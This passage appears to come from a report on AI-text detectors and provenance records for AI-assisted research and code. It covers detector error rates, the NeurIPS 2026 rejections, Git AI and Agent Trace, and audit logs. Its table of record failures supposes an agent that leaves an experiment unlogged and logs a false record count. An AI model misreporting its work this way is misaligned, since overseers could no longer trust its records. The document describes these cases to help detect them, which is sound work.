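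Running several detectors raises the chance of a false accusation. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each language model, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. If their errors had been independent, at least one detector would have flagged about 21% of human abstracts. The actual figure was 11.9% because the errors overlapped, but an editor who acted on any flag would still have accused about one human author in eight. Setting the error rate for the whole procedure avoids this problem. For example, if a detector tests each sentence of a 200-sentence paper, a false positive rate of 0.005% per sentence keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 1%, whether or not the errors are independent.

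A second detector may also contradict the first. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed (2025)* used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero disagreed about 108 of the first group and 10 of the second. An editor who wants a second opinion should decide how to treat a disagreement before running the second detector. Otherwise, the editor may be tempted to believe whichever result confirms their suspicion.

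### Whose writing gets flagged

A low average error rate can hide a high one for some writers. Earlier studies found that detectors flagged the work of non-native English writers more often than that of native ones, but the two groups may also have written on different topics and in different genres. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by comparing non-native writers' manuscripts with the same manuscripts after a professional editor had corrected them. Their 135,389 pairs came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three researchers works. The table shows how often five of the 13 detectors they tested flagged documents from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common.

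| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same human edits made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag text as AI-written and MAGE less likely, so both respond to style as well as origin. However, Park and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for every detector, so a rate of 100% may show only that the cutoff was wrong for that detector. They also tested no commercial detectors and had no native writers for comparison. Whether today's leading detectors are unfair to non-native writers therefore remains open. The *PNAS* result doesn't answer this either, because abstracts from a leading journal may not resemble a manuscript by someone writing in a second language without an editor. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing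 as AI-Generated (2026)* raises a similar concern about autistic writers, but its experiment used a detector from 2019.

Flag rates also vary by field. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested 642 published abstracts. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues warn that field-specific style may raise the scores, but much of the difference may be real AI use, because neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, including 74 in theology.

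#### Text that AI has only polished

The most common unfair flag may be one where the detector correctly identifies AI use but the editor misjudges what the AI did. When Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38%. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in Arabic. Originality.ai correctly labelled 92% of human articles, but only 12% after certain models had polished about 10% of the text.

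When a detector flags human writing that was edited with AI, whether the flag is an error depends on the journal's rules. If the journal bans AI wording, the flag points to a violation. If the journal allows AI language editing, the flag is a mistake, and a false positive rate measured on unedited human text won't include it.

The effect on precision can be large. Suppose that, of 1,000 papers, AI wrote 50 and polished 300, and people wrote the other 650 without it. Suppose also that a detector flags 97% of the AI-written papers and 64% of the polished ones, as Pangram did with older abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues, and 0.02% of those written without AI. It would flag about 240 papers. Almost none of them would have been written without AI, but about four in five would be papers that AI had only polished.

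This result depends on what counts as polishing. Karr and colleagues' prompt asked for at least some changes and did not limit the model to grammar, so many of its edits may have gone beyond proofreading. A test by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) gave a more favourable result. Its organisers asked GPT-5.5 to edit passages from ten papers written before ChatGPT, in ways the conference's policy allowed, and Pangram flagged none of the edited passages. With only ten passages, though, the true rate of flagging could be as high as about a quarter.

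### How NeurIPS acted on its scores

The organisers ran that test because they had to decide what to do about hundreds of papers. In 2026 the conference's track for position papers, which argue for a view, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. Pangram splits a paper into windows of text and flags each window where the probability of AI text exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote every word.

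With the default windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%, but with windows of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. The organisers chose the smaller windows, which miss more AI text but locate it more precisely. They also checked 159 papers from a comparable conference in 2022, and none scored 50% or more at the default setting.

They rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%:

- 77 scored at least 90%.
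- 79 scored at least 80% and met a further condition, such as an author having another rejected submission.
- 22 scored at least 50% and came from authors who had denied using AI or made no declaration.

Another 123 scored from 80% to just under 90% with no other grounds for suspicion. The organisers asked those authors for evidence of their own work.

Few of the rejected papers were probably free of AI text, but it is less certain that all of them broke the rule, since it allowed some AI editing. Counting flags on an author's other papers as support is also risky. A detector that misreads someone's style once will probably do so again, so two flags for the same author are not independent evidence.

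The 178 rejections normally allowed no appeal, so only authors in the group with weaker evidence against them had a chance to reply. The organisers argue that when authors use AI heavily, the research community should not have to distinguish responsible from irresponsible users. This is a reasonable argument about who should get a reviewer's time, but it would not justify a finding of misconduct, which can damage a career far more than a rejected paper.

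### The open-tv dispute

The unsigned pull request to the media player open-tv is harder to judge because there is no good evidence for either the maintainer's suspicion that AI generated it or the contributor's claim to have used only autocompletion.

The evidence is thinner than it first appears:

- **The size of the change** makes an agent more likely, but people also submit large changes, particularly with autocompletion.
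- **The missing agent signature** favours the contributor only slightly, since users can turn signatures off. Horikawa and colleagues point out that a dataset which treats unsigned commits as human would label these commits that way regardless.
- **The endorsements** from more than 240 users show that they agreed with the maintainer, but not that any of them knew how the contributor had worked.
- **The contributor's statement** is direct testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome.

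Suppose an agent is five times as likely as a person using autocompletion to produce a change like this. Someone who initially put the probability of an agent at 50% would be right to raise it to 83%, and someone who started at 10% would be right to raise it to 36%. The factor of five is a guess, and a commit detector could not supply a better one because it would respond largely to the size of the change.

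Logs from the contributor's editor, or a series of saved drafts, might have settled whether the contributor or an agent wrote the code. A conversation about the code would have shown whether the contributor understood it, but someone can understand code that an agent wrote.

Fredolx says on the page of the project, now called *Fred TV*, that they developed and maintained it alone and without pay for two years. Reviewing 8,770 lines is a lot to ask of one volunteer, whoever wrote them. Another open-source organisation, the Open Transit Software Foundation, has a policy, written by Brethorst (2025), that requires contributors to be able to explain every part of their code. It also lets maintainers close anything that looks AI-generated without debating whether it is. Maintainers can check whether a contributor is able to explain the code. Closing whatever looks AI-generated takes little effort,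 but it will sometimes turn away honest people whose code only looks that way.

### What to ask for after a flag

Journals need more than a detector's result when an author's reputation is at stake. In a newspaper report by 王 (2026), *AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何“不掉链子”*, an editor at the Chinese journal 科技通报 says the journal uses detector results only for reference and never rejects a paper because of them alone. If a paper raises doubts, the editors ask for the original data, images, analysis code and a statement of how the authors used AI, and consider these alongside the reviewers' questions. A legal researcher in the same report says any penalty requires sufficient evidence and a chance for the accused to explain and defend themselves.

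In a fair procedure, the editor would first tell the author which rule they may have broken and which passages raised the concern. The editor should also disclose the detector's name and version, the cutoff and the size of the text windows, because the NeurIPS figures show how much these settings can change a score. The editor can then ask for four things.

Dated drafts can show whether the author's argument existed before AI changed the wording. NeurIPS asked for an online version history that marked the paper before AI use, just after the largest AI edits, and as submitted. Authors had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result. This evidence can help distinguish AI that polished an argument from AI that supplied it, a distinction a detector's score can't make. But an author who kept no drafts may not have known that anyone would want them, so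 missing drafts should not count as proof of guilt unless the rules required authors to keep them.

Data and code let someone check whether the results are right, so they are worth requesting whenever an editor doubts a result, whether or not a detector has flagged the paper.

An author's explanation of the work shows whether they understand it and can answer for it. The editor might ask why the analysis excludes certain records, or what would change if it included them. A good answer won't prove that the author wrote the text, but it may matter more to the journal than who wrote it. The discussion should allow for the language the author is most comfortable in, or it could repeat the unfairness it is meant to correct.

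Detectors could also give better reasons for their scores. A graduate student in 王's report, faced with a score of 70%, asked which sentences were AI-written and what the evidence was. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose decisions rest on features with short, plain-language descriptions. The researchers extracted features from a language model's internal activity, had another model describe them, and kept only those whose descriptions predicted well where the feature would appear. On one set of unfamiliar texts, the best version had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.856 for a conventional detector trained on the same data. If an author could see which features led to a score, they could object that one is normal in their field. The features would still describe only the text's style, though, and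 wouldn't record who wrote it.

### What a score can and cannot support

An editor can reasonably use a detector to screen papers, as with commits, as long as a flag only leads to a closer look. If the flag is wrong, the editor has spent some time and asked the author a polite question. The editor should also examine some papers with low scores, because otherwise authors who use models the detector misses will never be checked.

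Scores are also useful for estimating how common AI writing is across many papers, where individual errors matter less and it is possible to correct for them. If a detector catches a share *t* of AI-written papers, wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, and flags a share *q* of the whole collection, then

estimated AI share = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In the first example, the detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it flags 19% of a collection, the estimated AI share is 20%. If authors move to a new model and the detector catches only 60% of its text, the same 19% corresponds to an AI share of about 31%. Estimating a trend therefore requires rechecking the detector's accuracy as models change. The estimate also depends on which detector is used. In the sample of 1,000 newspaper articles, Pangram labelled 50% as AI-written, while GPTZero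 labelled 40% as AI-written or mixed.

A detector's score alone cannot support a finding of misconduct, even when the detector is almost certainly right that AI worked on the text, because misconduct depends on what the rules allowed, what the author declared and what the author knew. A low score does not prove that a person wrote the paper, and no score shows whether the paper's results are correct.

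## Recording contributions while the work is done

Records made during the work, such as an agent's report of each edit as it makes it, can show authorship directly, so nobody has to rely on a detector's estimate from style. They can also preserve material that doesn't appear in the finished product, such as a rejected plan or the instruction that led to a line of code.

### Version history and commit trailers

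Most software projects already record contributions in a version-control system. Git, the most widely used, stores each commit with a snapshot of the files, a link to the previous commit, a date, a message, and an author's name and email address. Its "blame" command shows the last commit that changed each line of a file.

A Git history shows when a line changed and under whose name, but not who wrote it. Git takes the author's name from the settings on the computer, so an agent working on the researcher's laptop will normally commit as the researcher. Git also doesn't record edits made between commits. If the agent writes a filter, the researcher corrects it, and the agent changes it back before anyone commits, the history will contain one change by one author.

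The usual commit trailer for AI tools starts with "Co-authored-by:" and gives the tool's name and an email address. It applies to the whole commit, so the agent may have written all 400 lines of a 400-line commit or only one.

People also disagree about when to add a trailer. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* recommends naming the person who made the substantive creative choices as the author, even if an AI tool drafted parts of the code, and using "co-authored-by" for another person who contributed. Claude Code, by contrast, can add itself as a co-author. Two projects could therefore use different trailers for identical commits.

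A trailer is also only text. In a draft proposal for an internet standard on commit identity, Morrison points out that the older "Signed-off-by" trailer, which contributors use to certify their right to submit code, carries no cryptographic proof of identity, so the committer can type any name.

### How Git AI records individual lines

Git AI is an open-source extension that links each AI-written line to the agent session that produced it. Its creator started the project after finding that the line counts in Cursor's and Claude Code's dashboards never came close to GitHub's count of added lines. An agent may insert a line, replace it and then delete it, so the number of insertions is a poor measure of the code that remains.

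Git AI doesn't try to detect AI code. It relies on hooks, which are commands that run automatically when an agent uses a tool, and works as follows:

1. **Before the agent edits a file**, a hook saves a checkpoint. Git AI treats changes since the previous checkpoint as human work.
2. **After the edit**, a second hook saves another checkpoint. Git AI marks the lines that changed between the two as AI-written and records the agent, the model and the prompt.
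3. **When someone commits**, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges and attaches it to the commit as a Git note. A note is extra text that Git stores alongside a commit without changing it.
4. **When someone rearranges the history**, Git AI writes new notes to match.

A note might show that one session wrote lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file and another wrote lines 9 and 22–30. It also names the human author and links to the full session, which Git AI stores outside the code's history. To find where a current line came from, Git AI runs Git's blame command, which gives the commit that last changed the line and the line's position at that time. It then looks up that position in the commit's note.

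The fourth step is the difficult one because Git identifies a commit by a code calculated from its contents and its place in the history. Developers often tidy their history by "rebasing", which replays commits on top of newer ones, or by "squashing" several commits into one. Both create commits with new identifiers, while the notes stay attached to the old commits. After a rebase, Git AI takes the attributions from the end of the old branch, goes through the new commits in order and matches the lines. This usually finishes within a tenth of a second.

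Some operations still lose attributions. According to Git AI's list of known limitations, attribution doesn't follow a file renamed with Git's move command. Squashing through GitHub's website preserves attribution only with extra set-up. In its July 6, 2026 release, Git AI (2026) rebuilt the code that moves attributions between commits, because some teams had been losing them under heavy load. Git AI's *Changelog* also reports that updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor had each left some AI edits untracked without warning. A laboratory therefore needs to test its recording software after every update to its agents.

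OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), and Git AI is now part of the company. OpenAI therefore runs a tool that measures how much code its own agent, Codex, produces and how much of that code lasts. This conflict of interest is less of a concern than it would be with a closed system, because the code and the notes are open to inspection.

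### The Agent Trace draft

If every tool kept its own kind of record, an investigator would need different software for each one. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification by the company behind the Cursor coding tool, proposes a common format. Each record must have a format version, an identifier, a time and a list of files. The other main fields are:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
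| Version control | The system in use and the revision, such as a Git commit |
| Tool | The name and version of the software that wrote the record |
| File | The file's path and the conversations that contributed to it |
| Conversation | A link to the conversation and the line ranges it produced |
| Contributor | "Human", "AI", "mixed" or "unknown", with an optional model name |
| Range | First line, last line and an optional hash of the content |

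A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of text. Identical passages have the same hash, so software can use it to recognise a block of code after it has moved.

Very little of this is required. The draft's smallest valid example records only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without the model, conversation or revision. Line numbers in Agent Trace refer to positions at a particular revision, so a record without a revision soon becomes hard to use. The format also has no standard field for a person's name, so it can show that a human wrote a line but not which human. An investigator would have to get the name from the version history.

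The draft explicitly does not aim to track legal ownership or copyright, trace the training data that influenced a model's output, judge the quality of a contribution, or require a particular interface. For accountability, a bigger limitation is that it has no standard field for review or approval. A complete set of traces could show which model wrote the faulty filter but not whether anyone had read it.

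### Following the faulty line

Suppose the faulty filter is this line of Python, at line 120 of a file:

`clean = records.drop_duplicates("patient_id")`

The agent writes a one-line filter that keeps one record for each patient and discards the rest, including valid ones. The researcher changes the name `clean` to `cohort` in that line and commits the file on a separate branch. A squash merge then combines the branch's commits into one new commit on the main branch. The main branch has gained 30 lines near the top of the file in the meantime, so the filter moves to line 150.

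| Scheme | After the agent writes it | After the researcher renames the variable and commits | After the squash merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git history | Nothing yet | Researcher | Author of the new commit |
| Commit trailer | Nothing yet | Agent is a co-author of the whole commit | The same, if the new message keeps the trailer |
| Git AI | AI | Human | Human, if the note carries over |
| Agent Trace | AI | Mixed | Depends on the tool |

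The main difference is in the third column. Git AI would count the line as the researcher's, because lines that a person edits between agent runs count as human. According to Git AI's *CLI Reference*, each added line belongs to exactly one of three groups: human, AI or unknown. Agent Trace has a "mixed" type for both AI output that a person has edited and human code that an AI system has edited, so the label wouldn't show who wrote the line first.

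This difference is a convention, and other tools follow different rules. whogitit's *Core Concepts* describes a similar tool with a separate category, "AIModified", for AI lines that a person edits before committing. A Git AI README in one copy of the project still includes a count of mixed additions, although the current reference does not. Git AI also makes an exception for formatting software, which can change an AI-written line without making it count as human-written. The filter would therefore still count as AI-written if an automatic formatter moved it four spaces to the right, but not after the researcher changed the variable name.

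Git AI reports how many AI lines people committed without editing them. This number currently always equals the total number of AI lines, because an edited line no longer counts as AI. The match is therefore not evidence that people never corrected the agent.

None of the labels identifies the source of the error. The mistake is in `"patient_id"`, which the researcher never touched, so "human" is misleading and "mixed" is too vague. Git AI does record which lines a person overrode, and both Git AI and Agent Trace can link to the conversation, where an investigator may find out who decided that records with the same patient number were duplicates. If the researcher also committed the agent's version before editing it and kept the branch after the merge, the history would contain both versions of the line.

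The squash merge causes a separate problem because Agent Trace finds the commit that last changed a line and looks up that commit's trace. After a squash, that is the new commit, which has no trace unless a tool creates one. The draft leaves this to tool builders. An ordinary merge is easier to handle because the original commit stays in the history. Cursor notes that Jujutsu, another version-control system, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase. A hash stored after the rename could help find the line in its new place, but one stored before the rename would no longer match. If the hash covered a range of 16 lines, changing one name would stop the whole range from matching.

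### Recording how a text was written

Prose seldom has as detailed a version history as code, so the record has to come from the editor people write in. *The Hallmark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) presents HaLLMark, an editor with the language model GPT-4 beside the page. HaLLMark saves each prompt with the model's response and labels the prompt as a request to edit existing text or to generate new text. Many publishers make this distinction in their policies and don't require authors to report grammar checks. GPT-4 assigns the labels, and it was right for 96% of 150 test prompts.

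When a writer copies part of an AI response into the document, HaLLMark highlights it as AI-written and links it to the prompt. If the writer rewrites some of the words, HaLLMark attributes those words to the writer and keeps the rest highlighted. A timeline shows the prompts alongside the writing, and a chart shows how much of the text came from AI.

HaLLMark thus follows much the same convention as Git AI, and the same objection applies, because even if a writer completely rewords a sentence, the idea may still have come from the model. Writers can mark such passages by hand as "AI-influenced". Hoque and colleagues tried to detect influence automatically but found the methods too unreliable. The tool is meant to help writers follow a policy, not enforce one, so it also lets them remove labels and edit the history. Its record is therefore closer to a detailed declaration than to independent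 evidence.

Keeping a record can change the work it describes. Thirteen creative writers each wrote one story with HaLLMark and one with a plain editor that had the same model. The AI-written share averaged 3.5% with HaLLMark and 13.7% without it, although the writers sent about as many prompts. They may have used less of the model's text with HaLLMark, but rewriting that text also lowers the share, and one writer said the highlighting encouraged them to rewrite it. The difference could determine whether a story complies with a policy like that of the Authors Guild, which Hoque and colleagues describe as limiting AI-generated text to 5% without explaining how to measure it.

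People may also describe their contributions in more or less detail than the software records. In research on image editing, *Who Shaped What?* (2026) found that participants did not always attribute contributions at the level of detail in the provenance record. It suggests letting people add a note explaining which decisions they consider their own. The note would help with giving credit, but it should stay separate from the original log so that readers can compare the two.

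### Recording a whole project

A research project includes data, code, experiments and text, and its record has to connect them. W3C PROV, a general standard for describing provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium, does this with three kinds of things:

- **Entities** are things that someone or something produces or uses, such as a data file, a script or a draft.
- **Activities** are events that use or produce entities, such as running an analysis.
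- **Agents** are the people, organisations or programs with some responsibility for an activity. The word is broader here than in the rest of this subject, where it means an AI system.

In the filter case, the raw data, the script and the filtered data are entities, and running the filter is the activity that generated the filtered data from the other two. The AI system carried out this activity. PROV can also record that the system acted on the researcher's behalf, which helps with accountability because it connects the system's work to a person. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) notes that the same model suits AI-assisted writing, with its chain of prompts, drafts and revisions.

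PROV leaves its users to define the roles that people and systems play. CRediT provides a list of roles, but it was meant for human contributors. Bansal and Gangwani's *CreditMap* adds nine roles for AI contributions to PROV and keeps them compatible with CRediT. A project can then record what kind of contribution the model made to writing the script, rather than only that it took part. Their software captures events automatically by intercepting calls to language models, and it chains the entries together with hashes so that later changes are detectable.

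In 45 recorded sessions, CreditMap captured an average of 6.7 different roles, compared with 4.7 for CRediT. Converting a session's record to CRediT lost three distinctions on average. Some loss was inevitable because CreditMap's new roles are meant to make distinctions that CRediT lacks.

In a second, more informative test, Bansal and Gangwani took 250 questions with known answers about who or what had contributed to the work and compared how many could be answered from different records.

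| Record available | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Full CreditMap record | 94% |
| Roles and timeline | 72% |
| Roles only | 68% |
| CRediT roles | 18% |
| A yes-or-no statement that AI was used | 0% |

The full record gave correct answers to 235 questions (94%), and the yes-or-no statement gave none. Adding a timeline to the roles raised the score by only four percentage points, while adding the rest of the record raised it by another 22, so a list of roles with dates is a poor substitute for the full record. The results also depend on the questions. A yes-or-no statement can answer "Did the project use AI?", so its score of zero shows that the test included no question that easy. The records were also made by software working as intended, so the test doesn't show how gaps or false entries would affect the score.

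CreditMap's third study is much weaker evidence because it used four language models to simulate reviewers. The record made these simulated reviewers see attribution as much fairer and increased their trust somewhat. The effect on fairness was 3.31 standard deviations, which is enormous for a study of opinions and may only show that the models detected a detailed record of credit. It is unknown whether human reviewers would react the same way.

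### A laboratory example

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept full records of work with a physical instrument. One scientist directed a team of AI agents studying films of nanoparticles in three experiments at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, a facility in New York that produces intense X-rays. A lead agent divided the work among agents that operated the instrument, analysed the X-ray patterns, chose where to measure next and drew the plots. The sessions lasted more than 50 active hours.

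The system saved every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents. It also saved the old and new text of each change the agents made with their editing tools. Afterwards, an audit agent went through the messages and listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It then linked them, for example from an idea to the decision to adopt it, then to the code that implemented it and the result. At least two of three AI verifiers had to agree on each link.

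The scientist's share of the work varied enormously with the unit:

| Unit | Scientist's share across the three experiments |
|---|---:|
| Amount of text | Under 1% |
| Messages mainly about an idea | 58–72% |
| Individual ideas | 20–21% |
| Decisions about someone else's idea | 51–55% |

The second and third rows differ because the lead agent put many proposals in each message. In the third experiment, it wrote only 42 messages that were mainly about ideas but proposed 283 ideas. The scientist would therefore rank as the main source of ideas by message count, but the lead agent would by idea count. The last row is more relevant to accountability because it shows how often the scientist exercised authority over other participants' proposals.

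The record of corrections is especially useful because it shows who introduced an error, who noticed it and who fixed it. In one case, the instrument was supposed to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw in a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent then corrected the code. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, so a record with one name for each error would have omitted someone in most cases.

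An audit of this kind is more reliable for overall patterns than for single events. Luthra and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the labelling and had two OpenAI models and human annotators check samples. The OpenAI models confirmed 79–94% of the linked chains of events, and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. Counting only the chains that both OpenAI models accepted slightly lowered the share of decisions that drew on another participant's input, from 42–52% to 37–46%. But anyone investigating a particular decision should read the original messages, since the human annotator rejected at least one chain in seven. The results also come from one scientist at one instrument, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

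Few readers will want to go through 50 hours of messages. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a way to turn the record of a finished project into a short report. For each turning point, the report quotes the decisive message and lists the human and AI contributions side by side. It gives no overall AI share, on the grounds that a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and an author's final approval have no common measure. The full record can also reveal mistakes that no check of the results would find, such as an agent running experiments before anyone had agreed on the design.

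### A minimum record for one experiment

Sources differ on how much to record. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, say the record should include at least the model and its version, the settings, the prompts and logs, the outputs, and the edits people made. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds the information an AI system retrieved and its intermediate hypotheses, as well as criticisms, experimental decisions and human interventions.

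The shorter list covers the AI system's part well but leaves out most of what a forum would need to judge the researcher. The X-ray experiment suggests that decisions and corrections deserve entries of their own. A reasonable minimum for one experiment would therefore look like this, with invented entries for the filter case:

| What to record | Entry in the filter case |
|---|---|
| Plan and approval | Version 3 of the plan, approved by the researcher on March 4 |
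| Input data | File of 12,000 patient records, with its hash |
| AI system | Agent, exact model version, settings and standing instructions |
| Conversation | Link to the session in which the agent wrote the filter |
| Code | The commit used, with its line-level attribution |
| Run and outputs | Command, date, software versions, result files and 8,000 remaining records |
| Decisions | Agent proposed treating records with the same patient number as duplicates; nobody reviewed this |
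| Checks | Researcher inspected ten of the remaining rows and found no problem |
| Use in the paper | One figure and one sentence in the abstract |

Software can fill in most of these rows, but the researcher has to write down approvals, checks done outside the software, and reasons for decisions, ideally at the time. Luthra and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that could not fully reconstruct the reasoning behind microscope experiments from the instruments' logs.

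The row for decisions is the easiest to miss because an agent can choose a rule for duplicates without mentioning it. The standing instructions should require the agent to list every step that drops or changes data, and how many records each step affects.

Failed and abandoned runs also need a record. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the published run was the only one or the best of twenty. A short entry with the settings, the result and the reason for stopping is usually enough.

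A full record still won't let someone repeat the work exactly, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt and companies retire old versions. The record is mainly useful for showing what happened, while the saved code and data let others rerun the analysis.

### What the records cost

Text takes little storage. At about four characters per token, a session of 10 million tokens takes up roughly 40 megabytes, so 12 such sessions would fit on a memory stick. Recording is also fast, and Bansal and Gangwani measured less than 0.1 milliseconds per event. Copying a large dataset for every experiment takes more storage. A hash can identify the exact version used, but it cannot restore a lost file, so the laboratory must keep at least one copy. It must also keep its records long enough to investigate errors found after publication. The filter error came to light months after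 publication, and a laboratory that deleted its conversations when it submitted the paper would have had none to examine.

Maintaining the recording software is probably a greater burden than storing the records. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that in repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, some users lost notes because too many people were writing them at once. Few research projects are that busy, but any laboratory that uses several agents will have to keep its recording software compatible with all of them.

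Privacy is harder. A conversation about patient data may contain the data itself, and others may include passwords, unpublished ideas or remarks about colleagues, so publishing every prompt would be irresponsible in many projects. Git AI scans sessions for sensitive material, redacts it and stores the sessions separately from the code. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* has the researcher choose a privacy level before the report is written. This level determines, for instance, whether the report can include ideas from a brainstorming session.

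Some prompts are confidential. In security research, for example, a prompt may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Binkyte and colleagues publish the settings and structure of the work but replace the confidential text with hashes. If a journal later needs to see a prompt, the researcher can show it in private, and the journal can use the hash to check that the text is the same. This works only if the researcher still has the original. Hashes also protect short, predictable text poorly, since someone could hash every possible patient number and look for a match.

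The records can also be used to watch researchers. Git AI's dashboards show team leaders their team's usage patterns, live activity and return on AI spending. Some of this is ordinary management information, but a researcher who expects a manager to read every prompt may stop asking the agent basic questions, or may ask them in another program that keeps no record. Two of the writers who tried HaLLMark worried that such a tool could make people nervous about how much AI they seemed to use. The X-ray record preserved the scientist's slips, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. Mistakes like these are normal, and the agents caught both, but they could look bad in a performance review.

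Git AI limits this risk by letting only the person who created a session read its full transcript. This protects researchers, but an investigator could not read the conversation behind the faulty filter without the researcher's cooperation. For research, it would be better to keep the full conversations under restricted access and open the relevant ones only when someone raises a specific concern about a result. The laboratory should decide in advance who can open them, how long it will keep them and whether managers can use them to assess staff. Everyone on the project can have access to the shorter record of inputs, code, decisions and checks, since it contains most of what they need to find an error and much less of what people would want to keep private.

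## Checking whether a record is complete and truthful

A provenance record can fail in four ways, and each needs a different test. The examples in the table come from the filter case, where the agent loaded 12,000 patient records and kept 8,000 after filtering.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made an entry | The agent ran a thirteenth experiment and didn't log it | Start from a file, bill or job queue and look for the matching entry |
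| Someone removed or altered an entry | A person later changes "8,000 records left" to "11,000" | Compare the record with a copy or hash that someone else holds |
| The entry is false | The agent logs 11,000 although its code left 8,000 | Open the file or rerun the code |
| Nobody reads the entry | The log correctly shows 8,000, and nobody wonders why | Plant a harmless error and time how long people take to report it |

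### Missing entries

Much of the evidence on missing entries concerns commit markers, meaning the trailers, account names and email addresses that identify an AI tool in a project's history. These markers are optional. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. In the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code, the default for adding Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. A software update could therefore change a project's count of AI commits even if its programmers were working as before.

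Ghaleb checked 6,618 pull requests that a research dataset had labelled human based on the accounts that submitted them. Of these, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit signs of AI use, such as a trailer naming a tool or a link to an agent's session. Ghaleb ignored ordinary co-author and sign-off lines, which people also use, because counting them would have roughly tripled the figure.

The 5.0% is a minimum, because a search for markers misses pull requests that have none. Ghaleb also read the 40 "human" pull requests that a classifier had rated most like an agent's work. Fourteen disclosed AI use, 16 did not disclose it but had the structured style typical of agents, and ten were inconclusive.

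Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, found a similar gap between configuring an agent and recording its work. They collected 2,168 repositories containing files that configure Claude, Copilot or Cursor, but only 1,219 of these had any commits marked as an agent's. In the other 949, the developers may have tried an agent and dropped it, used it only to answer questions, or switched its markers off, but the commit history can't show which.

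When a marker is present, it is rarely a mistake. Hora and Robbes inspected 500 marked commits by hand and found that their search had classified all of them correctly, so the true error rate is probably below 0.6%. This mainly shows that the search had found real references to agents and not, for example, a programmer called Claude. The inspection could not rule out trailers that people had typed by hand, but few people have a reason to credit an AI tool with their own work.

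A marker is therefore strong evidence that AI was involved, but a missing marker is weak evidence that it wasn't. Suppose AI worked on half of a project's commits, and one in 1,000 of the others carries an AI marker by mistake. The table shows how these conclusions depend on the share of AI commits that are marked.

| AI commits with a marker | Chance of AI use if there is a marker | Chance of no AI use if there is none |
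|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 71% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 56% |

The middle column barely changes because commits made without AI almost never have a marker. In the bottom row, finding no marker raises the chance that a person worked alone only from 50% to 56%. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) deal with this by limiting their claims to AI use that leaves identifiable traces in commit histories. They found such traces for 29 AI tools.

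A laboratory can get closer to the top row by switching markers on for every agent and preventing staff from changing the setting. It should then check that the setting works by comparing the record with outside sources, because a missing entry usually leaves no visible gap in the record itself. If the model provider's bill shows 14 million tokens for a month and the saved sessions add up to 10 million, about 4 million tokens of work are missing. If the computer cluster ran 31 jobs for a paper that reports 12 experiments, someone should ask about the other 19. These sources can be incomplete too, since a model running on the researcher's laptop appears on neither the bill nor the cluster's list.

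### Altered entries and hash chains

Hash chaining makes it harder to change a log without anyone noticing. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it. Changing one entry therefore changes every hash that follows.

In a toy version with small numbers, we get each code by multiplying the previous code by 10, adding the number in the new entry, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry has no previous code, so we start from zero. The right-hand column shows the codes after someone changes 8,000 to 11,000 in the second entry.

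| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loaded 12,000 records | 69 | 69 |
| Filter left 8,000 records | 57 | 50 |
| Researcher checked 10 rows | 95 | 25 |

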